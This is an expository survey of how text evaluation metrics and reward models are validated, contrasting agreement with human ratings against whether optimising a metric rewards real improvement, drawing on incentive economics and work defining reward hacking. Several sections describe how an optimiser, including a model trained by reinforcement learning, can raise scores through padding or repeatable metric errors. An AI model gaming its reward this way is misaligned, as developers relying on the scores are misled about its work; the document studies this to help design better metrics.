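# Statistical and strategic alignment of evaluation metrics

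## Evaluation metrics and their agreement with human ratings

An evaluation metric is a rule that gives a numerical score to a system's output, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a medical question. Developers of language models depend on metrics because human raters are slow and expensive. Researchers usually judge a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same outputs, and they trust it if the two agree. This test was suitable when developers used metrics only to measure finished work, but they now also train models to raise the score, and a model can sometimes do that without producing better work.

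*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) names two properties a metric can have. A metric has *statistical alignment* if its scores agree with human ratings on ordinary outputs, ones that nobody has altered to influence the score. It has *strategic alignment* if the best way for an optimiser to raise the score is to improve what the metric should track. An *optimiser* is a training process, model or developer that chooses outputs solely for the sake of the score.

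### Kinds of metric

Many metrics score an answer, the *candidate*, by comparing it with another answer to the same task, the *reference*. The reference may be a professional translation or, in peer review, just another reviewer's report on the same paper.

Word-overlap metrics count the words that a candidate text shares with a reference text. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2002, measures the share of the candidate's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, and penalizes candidates that are too short. ROUGE, which Lin introduced in 2004 and which became common for summaries, measures how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-N as the number of matching sequences of N words divided by the number of such sequences in the reference. ROUGE-L takes the longest series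 of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new bridge". The candidate "the council rejected the new bridge" shares five of the six words and scores 5/6, or 0.83, on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, although it reports the opposite. "Councillors gave the bridge the go-ahead" is correct and scores 3/6 on ROUGE-1 and 2/6 on ROUGE-L. The formulas have another odd property. Their denominators depend on the reference alone, so extra words in the candidate never lower the score. (Many users therefore report a version that also takes account of how much of the candidate is superfluous.)

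Embedding metrics loosen the demand for identical words. BERTScore, the proposal of Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, uses the language model BERT to turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on the sentence around it. For every token $x_i$ of the reference it finds the most similar token $\hat{x}_j$ of the candidate, and it averages those similarities:

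$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i,\hat{x}_j)$$

The same calculation from the candidate's side gives a precision $P$, and the final score is $2PR/(P+R)$. The word "go-ahead" can now earn credit for matching "approved", but "rejected" can too, since words of opposite meaning often occur in similar sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and it correlated better with human judgments than the metrics then in use.

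Other metrics learn from human ratings directly. *QAScore* (2022) describes BLEURT as a regression model built on BERT and fitted to ratings from an annual competition for translation metrics. An *LLM judge* is a large language model instructed to rate an answer or pick the better of two. Developers train a *reward model* on human preferences, then use its score to guide the training of another model. The usual method assumes that people choose answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give $a$ a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts $r$ so that these probabilities fit the choices people made.

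### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, the metric scores it, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimum of this standard objective: $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta=1$, a lead of two points multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7, and at $\beta=0.5$ by about 55. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a cruder method that, like reinforcement learning, uses no information about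 why an answer scored well. It leaves the model unchanged; the model writes $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces how researchers in translation, captioning and summarisation began using word-overlap scores as rewards around 2016. This was sensible because they had previously trained models to predict the next word but evaluated them with a different measure, and reinforcement learning let them train on that measure directly.

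### Measuring statistical alignment

Take $n$ candidates, with a human rating $h_i$ and a metric score $s_i$ for each. Xu and colleagues measure statistical alignment by Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists, and where several people rated the same candidate they average those ratings first. Spearman's method throws away the scores themselves and keeps only their order. With $d_i$ for the difference between a candidate's two ranks, and no ties, the correlation is

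$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Here are five answers on which a metric and the human raters mostly agree:

| Answer | Human rank | Metric rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences sum to 4, so Spearman's $\rho = 1-(6\times4)/(5\times24) = 0.8$. Kendall's τ is based on pairs. Five answers make ten pairs, and the metric orders eight of them as the raters do and two the other way (A with B, D with E), so τ = (8−2)/10 = 0.6. The same two swaps lower τ more than ρ, so a ρ from one paper is not comparable with a τ from another.

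Correlation coefficients don't measure whether a metric's scores are at the right level. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than the human raters do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. Cohen's κ detects this because it measures exact agreement, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges both ways. It found that 36 had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also reached the top tier on κ, which was based on how well people agreed with one another. The level and spacing of scores can matter a good deal when a metric serves as a reward, because the exponential in the training formula depends on how far apart two scores are, while a rank correlation reflects only which is higher.

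### Single answers and whole systems

Researchers measure agreement between metrics and human raters at two levels. Segment-level agreement concerns individual outputs, for example whether a metric gives the higher score to whichever of two translations the raters prefer. System-level agreement concerns each system's average score, as on a leaderboard. A metric can have low segment-level agreement but high system-level agreement.

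*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports a test in which five LLM judges each decided 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine systems, for which human votes already existed. The judges agreed only weakly with the human votes on individual comparisons (median κ = 0.217). Agreement with the human ranking of the nine systems varied widely, with τ at 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for two others and 0.167 for the fifth. Leaving ties aside, the two best judges each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking, while the worst ordered 15 differently. Two inexpensive judges agreed with the human votes more closely than two larger models from Anthropic, so size did not predict a judge's quality in this test.

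Averaging many weak verdicts can produce a good ranking. If a judge picks the answer that people prefer 60 times in 100 and its mistakes fall at random, the better system will still tend to come out ahead over several hundred comparisons. But if the mistakes all favour answers with bullet points, the system that uses bullet points rises in the ranking, and further comparisons only make its lead look more secure. A ranking of a few systems can hardly distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that the observed τ for every judge was compatible with a simulation in which disagreements fell at random, but notes that this does not mean they were random.

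An optimiser can gain a great deal by exploiting a metric's consistent biases, but nothing from unpredictable random errors. Reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling also work on one answer at a time, so the relevant figure is the metric's segment-level agreement with human ratings, which is weaker than its system-level agreement. A high rank in a system-level comparison is therefore weak evidence that a metric will make a good reward.

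### How disagreement among raters limits the correlation

Human raters also disagree with one another, and this puts a limit on the correlation that any metric can reach. Write the average rating of an answer as $\bar y = f + e$, where $f$ is its true quality and $e$ is noise unrelated to quality. Even a perfect metric, one that returned $f$ itself, would correlate with $\bar y$ only at

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)}}$$

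The fraction under the root is the *reliability* of the ratings, the share of their variation that comes from quality.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) analyses 24,638 ratings of review quality from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers, meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of many papers) and authors rated the reviews on a seven-point scale. The paper divides the variance in the ratings into the quality of the review, the general leniency or harshness of the rater, and a remainder specific to the individual rating. For meta-reviewers, the variance from leniency was 0.458 times the variance from quality, and the remainder was 1.467 times. The reliability of one meta-reviewer's rating is therefore 1/(1 + 0.458 + 1.467), or about 0.34, which limits a metric's correlation with that rating to about 0.58. Averaging the ratings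 of five meta-reviewers for each review would raise the limit to about 0.85.

A modest correlation with human ratings can result from a poor metric or from noisy ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model's scores and people's impressions of how safe a street looks. Its raters agreed so little that the highest attainable correlation was only a little above 0.7. The model reached not much more than a third of that, so noisy ratings explain part of the low correlation, but most of it is due to the model.

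*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that the agreement between two human raters is generally too low to serve as the ceiling for a metric, because each rater's score carries its own noise, while an average of both carries less. The gap can be very wide. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) analysed a speaking test with 80 raters, in which the average fluency rating was so reliable that a perfect metric could have correlated with it at 0.99. A single trained rater's scores correlated with it at 0.62. A metric at 0.7 would beat the typical human rater on that test and still miss a large part of the information in the average rating.

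Having too few raters can also make comparisons between metrics unreliable. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) found that with a single set of human labels, the uncertainty ranges of the leading metrics largely overlapped, so their order could depend on whose labels the researchers used. With more annotators, the correlations rose and the problem mostly went away.

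All of this assumes that each answer has one true quality. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) surveys work that disputes this for subjective tasks. If half the readers find a text angry and the other half find it sad, the average label matches neither group's reading. I worry more about a less discussed assumption, that raters' errors are independent. When nearly all raters make the same mistake, they agree with one another, and the calculation counts the mistake as part of the quality $f$. Reliability therefore measures how consistently people respond to something in the text, which may not be what they were meant to rate.

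### What a correlation certifies

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent example of validating a benchmark against human judgments. The benchmark scores models that generate video predictions of what will happen when a robot carries out a given series of movements. Its scores agreed with human judgments in 88.1 to 93.2 per cent of pairwise comparisons, with Spearman correlations between 0.72 and 0.82. Figures like these support the prediction that the metric will mostly order further videos from models of this kind as people would.

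A metric's agreement with human ratings on a sample predicts its agreement on similar outputs. If the more careful writers in a class also wrote longer essays, a metric that counts words would correlate well with the teachers' marks, both on those essays and on later ones from the same class. If the pupils then learned that their essays were scored by word count, the correlation would collapse, because they could add words without taking more care. The original sample could not reveal this problem because none of its authors were writing for the word count.

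Even without gaming, a change in the kind of output being evaluated can overturn a ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared systems that sort search results by relevance. Human judges ranked certain comparison systems above all the systems built on language models, and LLM judges completely reversed that order. A correlation computed on a sample with few LLM-based systems would have revealed little of this problem. In tests by Xu and colleagues, too, LLM judges correlated most strongly with human ratings but were still vulnerable to manipulation.

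### Two research fields with the same question

Metrics and reward models do the same job of scoring texts, with human preference as the standard. Gehrmann argues that the two research communities hardly build on each other's work, and supports this with a count of citations from up to 300 papers per field and year between 2021 and 2025. Fewer than 10 per cent of the citations crossed from one field to the other, while almost 40 per cent of those in reward model papers went to other work on reward models. Gehrmann sorted the cited works by keywords in their titles and abstracts, which is a rough method, but the venues of the cited papers showed a similar divide.

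Two small experiments suggest what is lost through the separation. In the first, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric, on the hard translation questions from a benchmark for reward models. CometKiwi has 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better version 86 per cent of the time, against 80 for GPT-4o. Into German, it came within a point of the best large model. Into English, it did much worse, with 59 per cent against 71 and 77. The result shows that CometKiwi is a neglected competitor, but not that it is better in general.

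The second experiment tested whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. A dedicated model trained on the same kind of data reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, while the LLM judges reached between 0.42 and 0.50. Two of the judges agreed in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human raters. This suggests that the judges respond to the same features of a text, so adding a second judge may do little to correct the errors of the first.

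Evaluation metrics and reward models also share several faults, including a bias toward long answers, a confident tone, and style over content. Yet Gehrmann opposes merging the two fields, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the same model provided both the training reward and the final evaluation, there would be no independent check on the result. The fields also share a gap in their evidence, since reward models that score well on benchmarks do not reliably produce better models when used in training.

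### Whether human ratings are the goal

Human ratings have served as the standard so far. But someone who asks for a summary wants a good one, and a favourable rating is only evidence that it is good. If the ratings have consistent faults, a metric that agrees with them perfectly has those faults too.

Length is the most obvious possible influence on human ratings. Yuan and colleagues drew 5,000 comparisons from each of three public collections of human preferences and checked how well length alone predicted the choice. They report the result as an AUC, which here means the probability that picking the longer answer matches the human choice, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.609 for HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant), 0.594 for WebGPT (answers to questions with the help of web search) and 0.673 for SHP (replies to forum posts).

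People may have preferred the longer answers because longer answers often contain more, so these figures do not show that length itself swayed them. Goldberg and colleagues separated length from content in a randomised trial at the same conference. They took ten reviews of ten papers and made a padded version of each by repeating section headings as opening sentences, copying the summary into other sections, writing out the multiple-choice questions from the form and pasting in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without changing the substance. Each of 458 evaluators then rated the short or long version of one review, assigned at random, without knowing that the trial was about length.

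On a scale from 1 to 7, the padded reviews received 4.29 points on average and the originals 3.73. A randomly drawn rating of the long version of a review was higher than one of the short version with probability 0.64 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 0.69), counting ties as half. The effect was largest on whether the review "covers all the required aspects", and smallest, though still present, on whether it showed an understanding of the paper. It persisted among more experienced raters, with a probability of 0.61 for the 124 meta-reviewers. In the earlier breakdown of ratings, the standard deviation of review quality was about 0.76 points, so the 0.56-point gain from padding equals roughly three quarters of a standard deviation in real quality.

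The evidence is limited to ten reviews at one conference. The evaluators had volunteered, knew they were in a study and had no stake in the outcome. None of them had reviewed the paper in question, and people who knew it better might have been less impressed by the longer reviews. Still, random assignment rules out the possibility that the longer reviews scored higher because they were better. Language models can show the same bias. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) found that fixed filler sentences raised the scores given by a GPT-4o judge.

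Personal interest also distorts ratings. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated both reviews, one recommending that the paper be accepted and the other that it be rejected. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar ratings from people other than the author. Authors rated the unfavourable review 1.41 points lower. A user who rates an assistant's comments on his own business plan has a similar personal interest.

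Human ratings may still be the best measure available for many tasks. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a summary is useful or a review is fair. Ratings also partly reflect quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which editors rated reviews of an invented manuscript with known flaws, and the ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewers had found. Researchers can also correct for a known bias, although this may mean discarding most of the data. When Yuan and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, between 370 and 810 of each 5,000 comparisons remained.

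This reply is correct but incomplete. A summary metric that showed no agreement with careful readers would deserve little trust, and Xu and colleagues keep correlation with human ratings as their first test. But Goldberg and colleagues could call the higher ratings a mistake only because they had written the padding themselves and knew it was empty. Collecting more ratings would not have revealed the mistake.

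## What it means for a metric to reward the right improvement

The padded reviews in Goldberg and colleagues' trial earned about half a point more than the originals. Strategic alignment concerns whether a reviewer who cared only about ratings would choose to pad. That depends on the half-point gain, but also on how much a second reading of the paper could add to the rating and how much longer it would take than copying out the abstract.

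### The definition

A metric has full strategic alignment if it meets three conditions:

1. A real improvement in the work raises the expected score.
2. An empty change, one that adds nothing of value, does not raise it.
3. When the optimiser weighs the gain in score from each change against its cost, improving the work is the best move.

The condition on effort determines what an optimiser will do, and it can fail when the other two hold. Suppose a metric for summaries never goes up for filler, and goes up by a hundredth of a point when the writer corrects a false statement. If checking the statement takes an hour, a writer who wants a high score but dislikes work will leave it wrong. A metric can also reward filler and do no harm for a while. If an hour of corrections gains one point and an hour of padding gains half a point, the writer will spend every hour on corrections. But once a language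 model can supply the padding in seconds, the writer will gain more points per hour by padding.

Xu and colleagues use a narrower working definition. They require the score to fall after a *degradation*, which removes task-relevant information from an answer, and not to rise after a *manipulation*, which is meant to raise the score without adding such information. They describe a degraded answer as the work of someone saving effort, but a metric passes their degradation test if the score falls by any statistically significant amount, however much effort is saved. A metric may therefore pass even if a reviewer who skips half the reading loses only 2 per cent of the score and so still has a reason to skip it.

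There are good reasons to leave effort out of the working definition. The same padding takes a human reviewer ten minutes and a language model almost no effort, so a metric could be aligned for one and misaligned for the other. A metric that gives no credit for empty changes provides no incentive to pad, however little effort padding takes. But leaving effort out makes the definition stricter about padding than it needs to be and too lenient about effort. The definition also infers how a metric responds to improvement from how it responds to damage, which can be misleading. For example, a metric that compares a summary with a reference may penalise every missing fact but give no credit for a correct fact that the reference lacks.

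### A high correlation with the wrong incentive

Two invented metrics show that neither kind of alignment implies the other. Let the quality of an answer be its substance $s$, which has a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary answers. Answers also contain padding $p$, which varies independently of $s$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The optimiser has one unit of effort, which can raise $s$ by 1, raise $p$ by 1, or be split between the two.

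Metric A is $s+2p$. Its variance is $1+4\times0.01=1.04$, so its correlation with quality is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or 0.98, which almost any researcher would welcome. But the optimiser's unit of effort adds one point to the metric if it goes into substance and two if it goes into padding, so the optimiser puts all of it into padding and quality does not improve.

Metric B is $s$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. Effort spent on substance raises the expected score by one point and effort spent on padding does not change it, so a risk-neutral optimiser, which cares only about the expected score, puts all its effort into substance. Many researchers would still reject the metric because its correlation with quality is only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32.

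| Metric | Correlation with quality | Score per unit of substance | Score per unit of padding | Resulting gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $s+2p$ | 0.98 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B: $s$ + noise | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A general formula explains the difference. If a metric gives weight $w_s$ to substance and $w_p$ to padding, and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, its correlation with quality is

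$$\rho=\frac{w_s\sigma_s}{\sqrt{w_s^2\sigma_s^2+w_p^2\sigma_p^2+\sigma_n^2}}$$

The correlation depends on the weight on padding only through the product $w_p\sigma_p$. When ordinary writers hardly differ in how much they pad, $\sigma_p$ is small and even a large weight barely changes the correlation. But the optimiser responds to $w_p$ itself. If padding varied as much as substance in the sample, metric A's correlation would drop to $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, although the metric and the incentive would not have changed.

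Metric B works only because its noise is drawn afresh each time it scores an answer. Averaging 100 scores of the same answer would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 0.3. Many automatic metrics have errors that repeat instead. ROUGE, for example, always gives the same score to the same candidate and reference. If such a metric scores a certain text three points too high, it does so every time, and an optimiser that tries enough texts may find that text. Errors that look random across a sample of ordinary answers can therefore still be exploited.

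### Where the example could fail

The case against metric A assumes that the optimiser can shift effort to padding, that padding is easy, and that the optimiser knows how the metric responds.

Not every optimiser can redirect effort this freely. One unit of effort moves padding ten standard deviations above its ordinary level, which best-of-$n$ sampling from an unchanged model cannot do. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, with substance, padding and noise all normally distributed, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. Under metric A, the expected substance of that answer is 2.46 standard deviations above average, and its padding rises by only 0.05. Under metric B, substance rises by only 0.79. The metric with the higher correlation is better for an optimiser that only selects among ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the model itself, so it can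 make heavily padded answers common even if they were once very rare. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model slows this process but does not rule it out.

Under metric A, padding raises the score more than the same effort put into substance would, as long as a unit of padding takes less effort than two units of substance. In text, it usually takes far less, since the same filler sentences can go into any answer. A word limit discourages padding, because each filler sentence then takes the place of a useful one. So do diminishing returns on padding. If the score were $s+\sqrt p$, the optimiser would put a quarter of its effort into padding and the rest into substance, since beyond that point extra padding would add less to the score than extra substance.

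Having to know how a metric works is an obstacle for people trying to exploit it, but much less of one for reinforcement learning, which needs only a few padded answers to turn up by chance.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, note the usual objections to keeping an evaluation rule secret so that people can't optimise for it: people can work out much of the rule by watching its decisions, and secrecy gives insiders an advantage over everyone else. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who know only part of the rule, or only part of how their own characteristics influence one another. A designer has to account for what people know because it affects where they put their effort. Even when people fully understand both the rule and their own characteristics, finding a rule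 that induces the desired effort can be computationally hard.

### Paying for one task among several

Economists met the same problem in performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when a job has several tasks, incentive pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them.

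In their model a teacher chooses an amount of effort $t_1$ for basic skills, which a test measures, and $t_2$ for higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The teacher bears a personal cost $C$, the school receives a benefit $B$, and the school pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha$ for each point of measured performance. If the teacher is risk-neutral and devotes some effort to both tasks, the best rate is

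$$\alpha=B_1-B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The fraction, a ratio of second derivatives of the cost, is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If both benefits are 1 and the teacher gives up 0.8 units, the best rate is 0.2, the net benefit of the extra unit. If the lost teaching is worth more than the teaching gained, the best rate is negative, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

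Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best to offer no incentive pay. Suppose a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The builder willingly does a certain amount of work and does not mind how it is divided between the two tasks, so any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort to punctuality. Under a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either task and is willing to follow the owner's wishes, so the fixed fee is best even if the builder is risk-neutral.

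This result depends on strong assumptions, especially that people do some unmeasured work without a reward. A developer can do something similar by measuring with a metric but not training on it. This makes most sense when the model already does the task well, because the developer gives up whatever improvement training on the metric would have brought.

### Congruity and noise

Later economists separated the fault of metric A from that of metric B. Feltham and Xie introduced *congruity* in 1994. A congruent measure weights each task in proportion to its value to the employer. Budde points out that the issue does not arise in standard single-action models, where the worker has no other task to put effort into. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk, and treats many contract design problems as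 trade-offs between them.

The invented metrics illustrate such a trade-off. Value depends only on substance, so its weights on substance and padding are (1, 0). Metric B has the same weights and no distortion. Metric A has weights of (1, 2). If each pair of weights is drawn as an arrow on a graph, metric A's arrow points about 63 degrees away from value's.

Suppose instead that the worker's total effort is not fixed but has a rising cost, $\tfrac12(s^2+p^2)$, where $s$ and $p$ are the amounts of effort spent on substance and padding, and that the employer chooses how strongly to reward the score. Under metric A, each unit of substance comes with two units of wasted padding. The employer's best choice is a weak reward of a fifth of a point of pay per point of score, which yields a fifth of the greatest possible net benefit. Under metric B, the employer can achieve the full net benefit if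 the worker is risk-neutral.

A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for noisy pay. If $r$ measures the strength of that dislike, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, metric B yields a share $1/(1+9r)$ of the greatest possible benefit. Once $r$ exceeds 4/9, this share falls below a fifth, and the employer does better with the exact but distorted metric. A training process that averages over many scores is close to risk-neutral, so distortion should usually matter more to developers than fresh, unpredictable noise.

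Distortion causes harm even when the worker is not averse to risk. In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, Thiele studies a risk-neutral worker with limited funds and compares paying for additional performance measures with delegating that job to a supervisor. The supervisor is the better choice when the existing measure is distorted enough. For a developer, the corresponding choice would be between adding automatic metrics and hiring someone to take charge of the evaluation.

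### Which effort an evaluation can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse when additional measures can solve the problem. In their main example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score, and wants the student to study. An hour of study adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone, so each trick is the quickest way to raise one of the scores.

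In a simple example, an hour of study raises a student's test and homework scores by 2 points each, an hour of cheating raises only the test score, by 3 points, and an hour of copying raises only the homework score, also by 3. These rates stay constant. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. Any weight on the test between a third and two thirds has the same effect. Such weights exist because the student would need 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying to match an hour of study. But if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour to their respective scores, 24 minutes of each would match an hour of study and leave 12 minutes to raise the scores further, so no choice of weights could make the student study.

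Their theorem generalises this comparison. For any desired activity, find the least total effort, spread across any mixture of activities, that would produce scores at least as high as one unit of effort on the desired activity. If that total is less than one unit, no evaluation in which higher scores never lower the result can induce a person to spend all their effort on the desired activity. If it equals one unit, some weighted sum of the scores can. Whether suitable weights exist does not depend on the size of the effort budget or the rate at which returns diminish, although the weights themselves depend on both.

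Metric A fails the test because half a unit of padding can replace a whole unit of substance without lowering the score. A developer could add a second metric that rises with real improvement but not with padding. If padding raised both metrics, as it may when two LLM judges both score longer answers higher, the second would help little. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows every available activity and its effect on every score. Nobody has such a list for text, and the design could fail if the list omitted even one trick.

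An evaluator cannot always recognise gaming from the scores, because studying and a mixture of tricks can produce the same scores. The evaluator must therefore decide beforehand which activities are desirable, then choose weights that make those activities the best option for the people being evaluated. Kleinberg and Raghavan contrast this approach with earlier models, which tended to treat every strategic response as harmful. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, from working harder to coaching and cheating, and says that advocates of high-stakes tests want only three of them.

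Text also has borderline cases. Xu and colleagues count a rewrite that preserves an answer's meaning as manipulation because it adds no task-relevant information. But the same rewrite may be a real improvement if the metric should track how easily a reader understands the answer. A claim of strategic alignment therefore has no definite meaning until someone states what the metric should track.

### A guarantee against every exploit

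A designer might prefer a guarantee that does not depend on costs or on a list of tricks. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the strictest one. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected reward from the proxy, the measure that stands in for the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

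$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the rewards are *unhackable*. A proxy can be unhackable even if it gives the same score to two policies of different value.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. If the robot follows a fixed plan, a proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, although it treats some unequal sets as equal.

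Random behaviour removes this safety. Suppose one robot cleans the attic nine times in ten and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. Their true values are 0.9 and 1, but their proxy scores are 0.9 and 0, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem applies whenever the set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means that at least one policy can change slightly in any direction and remain in the set. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current state and action. The set of all policies meets the condition, and the set of all policies that come close to the best possible reward does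 too, so excluding poor policies does not avoid the problem.

The cause is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums have weights that are not proportional, some small change in the policy will raise one and lower the other. This is true even of the metric $s+0.01p$, since adding one unit of padding and removing 0.005 units of substance raises the score by 0.005 and lowers quality by the same amount. A useful metric can avoid this problem only by ranking every possible policy exactly as true quality would. A designer who had such a metric would not need a proxy, so a perfect guarantee is unattainable in general.

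Finite sets of policies are an exception. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, there is always a proxy that is unhackable and informative without copying the true ranking. An optimiser that must choose from a fixed list of policies can therefore be safe with an imperfect metric. Infinite sets that contain no open set may or may not have such a proxy, and it is not obvious which kind of set describes the policies a particular language model can reach in training.

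Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy can count as hackable because of one excellent policy with a low proxy score, even if no training process would ever reach that policy. Hackability also shows only that an exploit exists, not that anyone will find it. The condition on costs in strategic alignment is much weaker because it concerns only the optimiser's best move. If substance and padding cost the same, a metric of $s+\tfrac12p$ meets this condition even though it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a policy before deployment.

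### Related concepts

Goodhart's law, that a measure fails once it becomes a target, goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law describes a common outcome, but some metrics, such as Metric B, are strategically aligned and stay useful as targets.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an initial policy, and defines *reward hacking* as optimising for that proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the initial policy. By that definition, optimising for metric A is not reward hacking, because the padding leaves quality unchanged. It would be reward hacking if the padding displaced some of the substance.

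In psychology, a test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept it claims to measure. A test can lose this validity once people tailor their preparation to its scoring. *Adversarial robustness* means that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the output much. A metric that gives every answer the same score is perfectly robust but provides no incentive to improve.

### Honest incentives and poor measurement

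Researchers studying text metrics long gave little thought to incentives. Xu and colleagues note the opposite problem in *peer prediction*, a family of methods that pay people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth. These methods compare each person's report with other people's. (Proper scoring rules also reward honest reports, but are used when the truth eventually comes out.) Peer prediction researchers proved that honesty was a good strategy under stated assumptions, but seldom asked whether the highest-paid people had given the best reports.

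Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, call this missing property *measurement integrity*. They apply it to students who are marked on how well they grade one another's work. Good average incentives are not enough here, because a student who deserves a B can fairly complain about a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of an F.

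Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four submissions per assignment. The students differed in effort and leniency but reported their impressions honestly. Because the simulation included the true grades, the researchers could compare each student's reward with how accurately the student graded. A simple baseline rewarded students for grading close to the average of the four grades a submission received. Over many assignments, its rewards correlated almost perfectly with accuracy.

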